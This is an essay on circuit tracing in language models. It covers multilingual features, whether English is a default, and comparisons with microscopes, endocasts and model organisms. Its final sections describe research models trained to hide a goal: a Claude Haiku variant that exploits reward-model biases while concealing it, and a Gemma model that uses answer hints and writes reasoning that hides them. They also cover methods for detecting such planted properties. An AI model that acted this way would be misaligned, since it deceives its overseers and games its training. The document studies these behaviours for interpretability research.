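The synonym and heat features came from English prompts, yet they worked in French and Chinese, and Haiku answered in the right language. This suggests that at least part of the French and Chinese computation accepts the same inputs as the English one. If Haiku had a separate French mechanism for opposites, features from an English prompt should have done nothing or produced an English word.

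For the synonym swap, the researchers set the synonym features to six times their activity on the English synonym prompt, though about four times was enough to change the answer. This threshold was similar in all three languages, which fits a common mechanism, but the swap doesn't show how much the features matter at normal strength. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) reports that other researchers could also change language and concept independently by copying activity between prompts, and cites this as evidence for concepts that don't belong to any language.

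### The missing link

The graphs leave out the crucial step that turns "small" into "large". The antonym features seem to act by changing where attention heads attend, and an ordinary attribution graph doesn't show such effects. Lindsey and colleagues call this a kind of counterexample to their method.

Kamath and colleagues later used their method for explaining attention to explain part of the step for the French prompt. A limited set of heads carried information from the "small" features to the "large" ones. These heads attended to "petit" partly because of "opposite" features at the position they attended from. When the researchers inhibited those features, Haiku began to predict "petit" itself and French words of similar meaning, such as "faible". This supports the account of how Haiku finds the opposite in French, but a test in one language can't establish that the same heads carry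 this information in English and Chinese.

Evidence from an open model suggests that circuits in two languages can partly overlap. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, which works without a replacement model, gave Gemma 2 2B an English sentence about Mary giving someone a book and a card, followed by a French translation that stopped after "une", just before the word for "card". Gemma predicted "carte" with 99 percent probability. The traced circuit reused many of the signals from an English-only prompt and added two heads that attended from "une" back to the English word "card". But the matching rule was lenient. It counted a head or MLP that appeared in both circuits as a match if its incoming signals in the two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.25, which allows an angle of up to about 76 degrees between them.

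### Measuring overlap on translated paragraphs

To find out how common shared features are, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each pair of languages and each layer, they recorded the set of features active anywhere in the paragraph, $A$, and the set active anywhere in its translation, $B$. The overlap is

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

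If a paragraph activates 100 features in each of two languages and 40 are active in both, there are 160 distinct features in total and the overlap is 40/160, or 0.25. Some features are active on almost any text, so the researchers also measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Only overlap above this baseline suggests that the features respond to the shared content.

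Features in the first and last layers were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were shared more often. This makes sense if early layers assemble tokens into words and late layers choose which tokens to output. Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, and the increase was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese. These pairs are more informative because English and French share an alphabet and many word fragments, which could activate the same features for reasons unrelated to meaning.

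In a summary for a wider audience, Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model. It calls this additional evidence for "a kind of conceptual universality". The overlap measure alone supports a narrower claim, because it shows which features are active but not what they do.

### How the dictionary can change the result

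The measure also depends on how the transcoder divides up the model's activity. Suppose a dictionary with one feature for each concept in the model gives the overlap of 0.25 above. Other dictionaries for the same model could give very different results:

| Dictionary | Active in English | Active in French | Active in both | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature per concept | 100 | 100 | 40 | 0.25 |
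| Splits 20 shared features into English and French versions | 100 | 100 | 20 | 0.11 |
| Merges 20 English features with 20 French ones | 100 | 100 | 60 | 0.43 |
| Lacks half of the features found only in French | 100 | 70 | 40 | 0.31 |

A dictionary's size affects whether it learns features shared across languages or separate features for each language. To cover 1,000 concepts in three languages, a dictionary can have 1,000 shared features plus three that mark the language, or 3,000 features that each combine a concept with a language. The combined version needs more features, but one fewer is active per token because it needs no language marker. Limited space therefore favors shared features in a small dictionary, while a large one has room for the combined features, which the sparsity penalty mildly encourages.

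In their joint report on circuit tracing, Lindsey and colleagues observe that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. For example, other research suggests that models arrange numbers along a helix, but transcoders for the same task produce separate lookup features for particular combinations of numbers. Because transcoders can split structure this way, shared features are more convincing when they come from a large dictionary, such as the 30-million-feature one for Haiku, than from a small one.

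The comparison between Haiku and the smaller model also compares two dictionaries. If Haiku's dictionary was larger, feature splitting would tend to lower its overlap between languages, so dictionary size alone probably doesn't explain Haiku's higher overlap. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with as few as 300,000 features for both Haiku and their 18-layer research model, so Anthropic could measure directly how the overlap changes with dictionary size.

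The languages in the dictionary's training text also matter, though the direction of the effect is uncertain. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained only on English poorly represent both rare language-specific features and connections between languages, and that training on several languages preserves both. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) examined SAEs whose training text was 74 percent English, with the rest in German, French, Spanish and Italian. It found fewer language-specific features for these five languages than for the others it tested. French could therefore look more "shared" than another language partly because of the SAE's training text.

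### Varying the amount of English

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, controlled the mix of training languages. They trained four 12-layer models of about 178 million parameters on text that was 20, 50, 70 or 90 percent English, with the rest divided equally among German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They trained a fifth model without any English. They trained the CLTs on equal amounts of activity from each language, so that English would not dominate the dictionary even when most of the model's training text was English.

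They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages. If $p_l$ is the share of the feature's active passages that are in language $l$, the score for five languages is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \ln p_l$$

A feature active in only one language scores 0, one split evenly between two languages scores 0.43, and one spread evenly over all five scores 1. In all the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again toward the end. The model without English had the same pattern, so shared features don't require English as an intermediary. The pattern was absent in 4-layer models trained on children's stories.

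The circuits were less uniform than these averages suggest. The graphs contained multilingual groups in the middle layers for content words, such as "seasons" after a list of the four seasons, but the circuits for prepositions stayed largely specific to one language. This is reasonable, since the choice of preposition depends on the language's grammar.

One failure shows why shared features don't imply a shared circuit. In the model trained on 90 percent English, the graphs for the opposite of "men" contained a "men and women" group of features in most languages, but not in Arabic, where the model answered wrongly. When Harrasse and colleagues added the group's features to the Arabic run, the model answered correctly, so it could use them in Arabic but hadn't activated them on its own. The researchers tried strengths from 1 to 30 to find one that worked, so this test, too, provides little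 evidence about normal activity.

These models are tiny compared with Haiku, and their CLTs had replacement scores of 0.75 to 0.8. Harrasse and colleagues also report that 77 to 84 percent of the features specific to another language overlap with those specific to English, but these figures need correction. By their definition, at least half of the passages that activate a language-specific feature must be in that language. A feature could meet this condition for two languages only if its passages were split evenly between them, so the overlap can't be that high.

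### Is English the default?

The debate over whether models have an internal language began with the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to an intermediate layer to see which words the model would produce there. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) used it on Llama 2 and found English words in the middle layers even when the prompt and answer were in other languages. The paper proposed that the model works with concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, but did not conclude that the model first translates into English.

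In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) studied French, German, Dutch and Mandarin sentences. They found that models first represented words that carry much of the meaning in a form close to English, then produced them in the right language. Steering also worked better with vectors computed from English text than with vectors computed from text in the prompt's language. They concluded that models make key decisions in a representation space shaped heavily by English.

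Lindsey and colleagues consider Haiku's middle-layer features truly multilingual but found that English has an advantage at the output. The multilingual "say large" features have stronger direct effects on English words than on French or Chinese ones, which depend more on features for saying a particular word in a particular language. English quotation marks also favor the English word indirectly, by suppressing features that both promote "large" in other languages and inhibit it in English.

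Lindsey and colleagues therefore describe English as the default *output*. *LinguaMap* (2026) cites their work for the stronger claim that models often use English as the default internal *representation*. It also describes an internal "English-thinking" phenomenon.

A default toward English output could itself explain much of the logit-lens evidence. Suppose a language-neutral concept of largeness gives the English word "large" a score of 2 and the French word "grand" a score of 1.5. If these are the only two candidates, the logit lens assigns "large" a probability of 62 percent and ranks it first every time. A language-neutral concept can produce this result even if it is only slightly better connected to the English word.

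Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested whether the amount of English found in a model's internal states depends on the probe. They applied several probes to the same states, using models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The logit lens found the most English. The tuned lens, which learns to predict the model's final output, found more of the language that the task called for. A probe that compared each state with the typical states for each language, without decoding any words, did too. They conclude that "the choice of probe is itself part of the claim". The model also mattered, as English was more prominent in Llama 2 than in Apertus, which has much broader language coverage.

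Similarity to English is also weak evidence that English is central. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tracked how models internally formed answers to maths problems in 11 languages. The process was similar across languages and broadly matched the one in English, which the paper interprets as a sign of an English-centred pathway. But a process that is similar across all the languages would match the English one whether or not English has a special role.

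Interventions give a more direct test. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, paired translations that a model did badly, such as Kashmiri to Chinese, with translations of the same sentence that it did well, such as Hindi to English. They copied the residual stream at the prompt's last token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying began to switch the output to English around layer 16 and eventually did so in 68 to 94 percent of cases, depending on the languages. States from unrelated sentences worked equally well at that layer. Using the state from the matching sentence helped only from layer 17 onward.

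Outputs switched to most other target languages later, around layers 22 to 24, and less often. The share of switched outputs ranged from 44 percent for Khmer and Chinese to 8 percent for Ukrainian and Russian. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in a Qwen and a Llama model and interpret the early stage as an English default. But the copied states came from prompts that asked for English, so the experiment shows that English is unusually easy to impose in the middle layers, not that the models pass through English when nobody asks for it.

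Qian and Scherrer also tried to produce the switch with SAE features. They checked features for the relevant languages by hand and changed three to seven of them per layer in Gemma. At the layer where the switch began, copying whole states put 76 to 97 percent of outputs into English, but changing the features left the share between 0 and 5 percent, the same as with no intervention. The SAEs were accurate, with reconstruction errors of only 4 to 10 percent of the stream's length. Adding the average difference between good and bad runs did work, so the model responds to a direction for English that no small set of these features captures. A transcoder could also miss such a direction, so the multilingual features in Haiku's middle layers don't rule out a role for English there.

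## Instruments, casts and model organisms

The findings about reasoning, planning and multilingual features all started from a substitute, which researchers then checked against the original model. Other sciences also study one thing to learn about another, and three of their methods resemble parts of circuit tracing:

- An instrument, such as a thermometer or a microscope, responds to the thing under study and gives a reading.
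- A cast takes on the shape of a surface by touching it, and keeps that shape after the original is gone.
- A model organism, such as the laboratory mouse, is a complete system with workings of its own, which biologists study to learn about other species.

An instrument reading is informative because the thing under study helped cause it, and a cast is informative because contact with the surface determined its shape. A model organism is informative about another species only if the two work in similar ways, and studying the model organism alone cannot establish that.

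### What makes a reading trustworthy

In "Microscopes", a chapter of *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Hacking quotes a textbook that defines a microscope image as a map of the interactions between the specimen and the radiation that forms the image. The image therefore depends on the instrument as well as the specimen, and some of what appears in it may be an artefact of the instrument or of how the specimen was prepared. Into the 1860s, microscopists seriously debated whether certain globules, which turned out to be artefacts, belonged to living material. In 1800, Xavier Bichat, often regarded as the founder of the study of tissues, would not allow a microscope in his laboratory because he thought that people each see obscure images in their own way.

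According to Hacking, microscopists learn to recognize artefacts mainly by doing things to specimens, and they need little optical theory to do so. When a biologist injects fluid into one part of a cell and sees the needle pierce the wall at that spot, the action confirms the image. Agreement between instruments also helps. Small dense bodies in blood platelets appear under both electron and fluorescence microscopes, which rely on different physical principles, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if both produced the same artefact. Microscopists can also make a tiny grid and view it under the microscope. If they see the grid they made, they know the image is right.

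The philosopher Bas van Fraassen was more cautious. He counts something as observable only if people can perceive it without an instrument (Larraín 2024). Jupiter's moons qualify because a person could travel there and look at them, but a single-celled animal doesn't, because nobody can shrink to its size. In his view, called constructive empiricism, accepting a theory means believing only that it is "empirically adequate" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*), which means that it is right about what people can observe. A scientist can therefore use microscope images without believing in the tiny structures they seem to show.

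The chapter *Experience generalized* argues that Hacking used the wrong standard when he asked whether people see through a microscope. Experience gets its authority from an unbroken physical connection with the thing observed, which an instrument can provide without human senses. This standard suits neural networks better, since nobody can perceive a residual stream without a computer.

### What an endocast records

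An endocast is a cast of the inside of a braincase. Some form naturally when sediment fills a skull and hardens, and researchers make others from plaster or scans. Brains don't fossilize, so endocasts are the only direct evidence of brain shape in extinct species.

But the sediment touched the bone, not the brain. Even in life, thick membranes separate the brain from the skull, as Hawks points out in *Research highlight*. A fold of the brain appears on an endocast only if it first left a mark on the bone. Blood vessels also leave marks, as do sutures (the joints between skull bones). Beaudet (2017) adds in *The Emergence of Language in the Hominin Lineage* that endocasts give no information about the structures beneath the brain's outer layer.

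An endocast is a more reliable guide to a brain's size than to its folds. *Digitized endocasts and brains* reports that endocasts often reflect brain size accurately in adult mammals and birds, although membranes, blood vessels and fluid add some volume. In *Are endocasts reliable proxies for brains?*, Dumoncel, Subsol and colleagues (2020) compared brain and endocast in five living people. The lower parts of the two surfaces mostly lay within 2 millimetres of each other, while the upper parts differed more. On average, 80 percent of the lines detected on an endocast had a counterpart with the same name on the brain within 10 millimetres. That is a lenient standard, because neighbouring folds are at most about 10 millimetres apart.

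A larger comparison of 75 living people, described in Advanced Science News' *First objective framework for decoding fossil brain imprints* (2026), found that about 12 percent of the marks on endocasts matched no fold in the brain. These marks looked like the imprints of folds and were most common near the top of the head, and their cause is not yet known.

### The dispute over the Taung fossil

The best-known argument about an endocast concerns a child's skull from a quarry at Taung in South Africa. The anatomist Raymond Dart received it in November 1924 and announced a new species, *Australopithecus africanus*, in *Nature* the following February (Rowan and Wood, 2024, *Dart and the Taung juvenile*). The skull had a natural endocast of just over half the brain.

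Dart thought he could see the lunate sulcus on the Taung endocast. In apes, this crescent-shaped groove lies near the front edge of the main visual area. The groove Dart identified lay further back than an ape's would. He took this as an advanced feature, since expansion of the areas in front of the visual area would push the groove backwards. Falk (2014), in *Interpreting sulci on hominin endocasts*, reports that Dart had mistaken a suture for the groove. Dart acknowledged the error in a manuscript that he finished by 1929 but never published.

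The argument continued for decades, mainly between Falk and the anthropologist Ralph Holloway. Holloway and colleagues held that an apelike position for the lunate sulcus would conflict with other folds on the endocast, and that the suture covers the place where a groove further back would lie. Falk replied that a groove would fit in the apelike position. *Ape‐like endocast of “ape‐man” Taung* (Falk, 1989) reports only a small dimple that probably marks one end of the groove, because the groove itself is not visible. By 2014, according to Falk, most specialists agreed that Taung has no clear lunate sulcus.

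The disagreement then moved to Stw 505, an endocast from another fossil of the same species. Holloway and colleagues identified a lunate sulcus towards the back, while Falk thinks the mark looks more like part of a different groove, the lateral calcarine sulcus. Both sides can see the mark, so a sharper scan might not settle which part of the brain made it.

De Jager, Gilissen and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas of cortical sulcal imprints on Pan endocasts*, found the lunate sulcus on all 21 chimpanzee and bonobo endocasts they examined. If this groove almost always leaves a mark in apes, its absence from the apelike position on Taung is some evidence that it wasn't there. This evidence is limited because the apes were adults and Taung was a child, and because the people labelling the ape endocasts knew roughly where to expect the groove. The groove could also be hidden under the suture.

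In 2025, Holloway, Hawks and others published a reanalysis of Taung that compared the endocast with large samples of chimpanzee and human brain scans. Hawks reports that the endocast has a slight bulge where a lunate sulcus might otherwise run. Most human brains have this bulge, but only 1.8 percent of the chimpanzee hemispheres had it. The bulge could explain why nobody can find a clear groove, but whether it affects brain function is unknown.

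### Testing experts on a known brain

Nobody can compare the Taung child's endocast with the brain itself. In *What do brain endocasts tell us?*, Labra, Mounier and colleagues (2023) therefore tested experts on a case where the brain was known. They scanned a 34-year-old volunteer's head in one session and made two models, one of her brain and one that closely resembled an endocast. Fourteen researchers received only the endocast model and drew and named every fold they could identify on five views of it.

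The score for each drawing combined overlap with distance:

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|} + 1 - \frac{D}{100}\right)$$

Here $A$ is the set of pixels in the drawing, $B$ is the set in the real fold, and $D$ is the average distance in pixels from the drawn line to the nearest part of the fold, capped at 100. A perfect drawing scores 1. A line that runs 10 pixels from the fold without touching it scores (0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.45, so a drawing can get a middling score by being close to the fold without overlapping it.

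Average scores for individual folds ranged from 0 to 0.57 with the experts' own names for the folds, and from 0.40 to 0.64 after Labra and colleagues corrected wrong names on drawings that followed a real fold. They conclude that experts can perceive the imprints of folds reasonably well but have trouble naming them. The corrected scores somewhat overstate how well experts perceive the imprints, because the corrected analysis left out drawings that matched no real fold.

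Several experts had drawn the same nonexistent folds. Some followed grooves along the lambdoid suture, the structure that had misled Dart a century earlier. Others seemed to draw what they expected to find. Experts often drew the superior frontal sulcus, for example, as a nearly straight line, although the volunteer's fold took a different course. The task's reference atlas showed straight folds, which may have encouraged this. The experiment covered one brain, so it can't give a general error rate, but it shows that agreement among experts can come from shared training as well as from the cast.

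Labels on transcoder features can be wrong in the same way, as the mislabelled addition features showed. Researchers could correct those labels by testing more sums, but palaeontologists can't run further tests on an extinct brain.

### From one organism to another

Biologists study how a mouse works and then infer that humans work similarly, whereas an endocast is a record of the skull itself. In *What's So Special about Model Organisms?* (2011), the philosophers Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli distinguish the phenomenon an organism is supposed to represent (its representational target) from the range of other organisms the results should cover (its representational scope). A finding about cell division in yeast may apply to nearly all animals and plants, while one about a mouse's sense of smell may apply to few species beyond rodents.

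In *Model Organisms Are Not (Theoretical) Models* (2015), Arnon Levy and Adrian Currie ask what justifies this step. Theorists who build a mathematical model can compare its parts with what they know of the target. Biologists often can't make that comparison, so they rely on circumstantial evidence, above all common descent. Mice and humans inherited much of their cellular machinery from the same ancestors, so a mechanism found in one is likely to exist in the other.

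A model organism that is likely to resemble its target may still differ from it, and checking a particular mechanism leads to a problem that Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). To justify an inference from the model organism to the target, researchers need to know that the mechanism works similarly in both. But if they already knew how it worked in the target, they wouldn't need the model organism. Steel proposes comparing only the steps where differences are most likely, and concentrating on late steps through which all the earlier ones act. For example, aflatoxin, a poison made by moulds, readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Researchers can judge which animal is the better guide to humans by comparing how the livers of all three process the poison, without exposing people to it.

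### Do mice respond to injury as humans do?

Two papers on inflammation reached opposite conclusions from the same data. In *Genomic Responses in Mouse Models Poorly Mimic Human Inflammatory Diseases*, Seok and colleagues (2013) studied people with serious injuries, people with burns and volunteers given a bacterial toxin. They compared the genes whose activity had changed significantly in humans with the corresponding genes in mice under similar conditions. The changes in humans explained between 0 and 10 percent of the variance in the mice, which is close to chance.

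Keizo Takao and Tsuyoshi Miyakawa responded in 2015 with *Genomic Responses in Mouse Models Greatly Mimic Human Inflammatory Diseases*. They included only genes that had changed significantly in both mice and humans, and found strong correlations between the two species.

An invented example shows how both results can come from one set of measurements. Suppose 100 genes change significantly in humans, and only 40 of them also do so in mice:

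| Genes compared | Number | Same direction in both species | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant change in humans and mice | 40 | 34 | 85% |
| Significant change in humans only | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| All genes with a significant change in humans | 100 | 64 | 64% |

The 60 genes in the middle row hardly respond in mice, so the direction of their small changes is mostly noise. The species look similar if these genes are left out, but including them makes the mouse look like a poor guide.

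Seok and colleagues asked whether a mouse would show the changes that occur in a patient, which matters when mice are used to search for treatments. Takao and Miyakawa asked whether genes that respond in both species respond in the same way. They excluded the mouse model's clearest failures, the genes that respond in people but not in mice, so their result can't establish that mice are a good guide overall. It does show that the two species share a response that researchers might learn from.

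The same choice arises when comparing dictionaries. The match Li found between two training runs depended on whether inactive features were included. A claim that a substitute "resembles" the original therefore needs a list of what was compared.

### Where circuit tracing fits

Circuit tracing combines elements of all three methods, and its claims inherit the weaknesses of whichever element they depend on:

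| Method | What supports the inference | How it fails | Counterpart in circuit tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | A causal connection from the thing to the reading | Artefacts | Recorded attention weights, MLP outputs and feature activities |
| Cast | A close fit to a surface | Marks with other causes, and no access to the interior | A transcoder trained to match MLP outputs |
| Model organism | Similar workings | A step that differs in the target | The steps from feature to feature in the substitute |

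The activity of a "Texas" feature is a reading of the original model's state, much as a thermometer's level is a reading of a room's temperature. The local replacement model adds the errors back, so each feature receives the same residual stream as in the original run, and its activity depends on what the original model did with the prompt. This is true even if the label "Texas" is wrong.

The transcoder behind that feature is closer to a cast. Training adjusted it until it approximately matched billions of recorded MLP outputs. It fits more closely than an endocast, which follows only the brain's outermost surface, because it has to match the output of every layer. But within each layer, training compares only the outputs, not how the neurons produce them. Training also did little to constrain the fit on kinds of text that were rare in the recorded data, which is why the graph for a request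 with scrambled spelling consisted almost entirely of error nodes.

An edge between two features depends on how the substitute divides the MLP's output among its features. Suppose an MLP adds 3 units to the direction that a "Texas" feature reads. One transcoder might attribute all 3 units to a "Dallas" feature, while another might attribute 2 to "Dallas" and 1 to a feature for cities in general. Both reconstruct the MLP's output exactly and give "Texas" the same activity, but the edge from "Dallas" is 3 in one graph and 2 in the other. Researchers can't tell which is right from the recording of that run, so they have to change the prompt or intervene.

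Circuit tracing lacks the support that biologists get from common descent. A mouse and a human share ancestors, but a transcoder starts from random weights and resembles the MLP only as far as training makes it. A transcoder can also differ from the MLP because training penalizes it for using more features. Researchers set this penalty themselves, so its effects are easier to study than those of the millions of years of separate evolution that can make two species differ.

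### How well the microscope comparison holds

Lindsey and colleagues begin their account of the method's limits by writing, "Like any microscope, our tools are limited in what they can see". They compare features to cells, but add that cells are well defined and features are not. In the joint report on circuit tracing, Lindsey and colleagues use the microscope comparison again to argue that existing "microscopes" are now good enough for researchers to spend more time on the biology.

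The microscope comparison is misleading about what makes a network hard to study. A microscope reveals things too small to see, but a researcher with access to a network's weights can already record every neuron's activity exactly. The difficulty is finding a readable description of those numbers. A transcoder learns one from data, and unlike a lens, it is influenced by which patterns are common and rewarded for representing them with fewer parts.

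Van Fraassen's caution also applies differently here, because the model's intermediate activity can be measured. A researcher could accept a transcoder as a good predictor without believing that the model contains its features, and Bricken and colleagues took a similar attitude to their sparse autoencoders. But even this modest acceptance requires the transcoder to predict how the intermediate activity will respond to changes. Existing transcoders do so reasonably well over a few layers and much worse over many.

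Hacking's ways of recognizing artefacts provide a stricter test of the comparison. Researchers can intervene more freely than most microscopists. They can run the original model on the same prompt as often as they like, change any internal number and restore the model after every experiment. Nobody can alter a fold in the Taung child's brain to see whether the skull changes, and ethics rules out many experiments on people. Access to the original model also makes Steel's circle less of a problem, because researchers can check a doubtful step there.

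One remaining difference is that researchers usually intervene along a direction supplied by the transcoder, whereas a biologist's needle is separate from the microscope. A flawed direction can therefore distort the test too. Researchers can avoid this by copying the original model's own activity from one prompt to another, as in the experiments on rhymes in Gemma, but then they can't change one feature at a time.

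Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Electron and fluorescence microscopes work on different principles, but cross-layer and per-layer transcoders both learn to predict MLP outputs using few features, so they may share mistakes. Suppose each kind of transcoder shows a nonexistent step in 10 percent of graphs. If their mistakes are independent, both show one in only 1 percent. If four fifths of the mistakes come from a shared cause, both do so in at least 8 percent, and agreement adds little. The "Texas" step has better support because researchers also found it among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, without a transcoder. Methods disagree about how models represent numbers when adding.

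Lindsey and colleagues suggest judging the method mainly by its discoveries, as people judge a microscope. That is a reasonable way to decide whether a tool is worth developing, but it can't show whether a particular discovery is real. The globules that nineteenth-century microscopists saw in tissue also looked like discoveries, but they were artifacts. To catch such errors, microscopists needed specimens whose structure they already knew, and AI researchers can likewise make models with known structure.

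### Models with a property planted in them

In AI research, a model organism is a model that researchers train to have a property they want to study, such as a hidden goal. Unlike a mouse used to study human disease, it is often made from the model it stands in for. A fine-tuned version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, starts with Haiku's weights, so it probably keeps most of Haiku's mechanisms. The planted property, however, may have no counterpart in models trained normally.

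Anthropic made a version of Haiku whose hidden goal was to exploit flaws in its own training. Reward models score answers during training, and this version favoured the kinds of answer they supposedly overrate, but avoided revealing this when asked. Lindsey and colleagues traced some of its answers and found that features connected with reward models' biases helped produce the behaviour. Fine-tuning had tied these features to the model's representation of its assistant role, so they could be active in conversations unrelated to reward models.

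The graphs thus revealed a mechanism that was not apparent from the model's answers. The company that planted the goal also did the tracing, so this tested the method on a known target. It did not measure how often people who knew nothing about the goal would have found it, or how often they would see signs of a hidden goal in an ordinary model.

In *Believe it or Not* (2026), Singhal and Kumar used a transcoder differently. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to use hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions and to write plausible reasoning that never mentioned the hints. The model answered 98 percent of questions correctly with hints and 38 percent without. Assuming it would have got that 38 percent right anyway, it relied on the hints to answer nearly all the others (60 of the remaining 62 percent).

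Singhal and Kumar then applied cross-layer transcoders that Google had trained on the unmodified Gemma. They expected these transcoders to fit the old computation and fail on anything new, so a rise in reconstruction error would show where fine-tuning had changed the model. The error rose mostly in layers 20 to 23. Two features, in layers 12 and 15, were active on every test prompt in the fine-tuned model and on none in the original. They consider these features candidates for part of the hiding mechanism.

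A rise in error can have several causes. A layer might compute something new, or it might perform the same computation on unfamiliar inputs from earlier layers. Fine-tuning had also changed the format of the answers, and the transcoders couldn't separate this harmless change from the model's reading of hints. The signal specific to hints was about a tenth as large as the total change, so the two features could mark the new format. A more direct test would be to suppress them and check whether the model began to mention the hints.

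The small size of the hint signal also weakens another of the paper's conclusions. The pattern of extra error was nearly the same with correct hints as with wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.971. Singhal and Kumar regard this as proof that the mechanism conceals hints regardless of their content. But suppose each measurement is the sum of a shared change in format and a separate effect of the hint, and the shared part varies ten times as much. Even if the two hint effects were completely unrelated, the correlation would be

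$$\frac{10^2}{10^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.99$$

A high correlation is therefore what a change of format alone would produce, and it gives little information about concealment.

### Using planted properties to calibrate the substitute

Calibration means measuring how an instrument responds to known cases, so that people can interpret its response to unknown ones. To calibrate circuit tracing, researchers could train some models with a planted property and others without it, then give them to analysts who don't know which is which. The researchers would count how often the graphs reveal a planted property and how often analysts report one that isn't there.

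The control models matter as much as the planted ones, and a reliable result requires many of them. If analysts raise no false alarms on 30 control models, their true false-alarm rate could still be almost 10 percent, because an analyst with a 10 percent rate would raise none on 30 models about 4 percent of the time ($0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$). The controls also need fine-tuning on something harmless. Otherwise the analysts might detect only that a model had been fine-tuned, which is the same problem the change of format caused in the Gemma study.

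Researchers could also vary the strength of the planted property, as chemists test a method on increasingly dilute solutions. One version of a model might use hints on nearly all questions, another on half and another on a tenth. The method's detection limit is the strength below which the graphs no longer show the mechanism. Knowing this limit would help researchers interpret graphs in which a suspected mechanism doesn't appear. Repeating the test with transcoders of different sizes would show whether a larger dictionary lowers the limit.

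Singhal and Kumar knew that their model used hints because they had trained it to, but they didn't know which layers or features produced this behaviour. Researchers can therefore use the model to test whether a method detects that something has changed, but not whether the resulting graph has the right steps. The hand-built networks described earlier have known steps, but they are tiny. For larger models, researchers can partly solve this problem by planting behaviours that require a particular intermediate result, such as made-up facts that a model has to combine, and then checking in the original model whether changing that result changes the answer.

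Results from planted properties also have to carry over to natural ones. Fine-tuning on a narrow task may produce a mechanism that is unusually strong or concentrated in a few layers, while a goal that develops gradually during ordinary training might be spread over many features and entangled with useful abilities. A method could then find nearly every planted goal and miss most natural ones. Researchers can't rule this out without knowing what natural cases look like, which is the extrapolator's circle again. But they can plant the same property in different ways, such as by fine-tuning one model and adding a small share of text to the original training data of another. If the detection rate stays about the same, they have more reason to expect it to hold for natural cases. If it drops as the training becomes more like ordinary training, the rate for the easiest cases overestimates the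 rate for natural ones.
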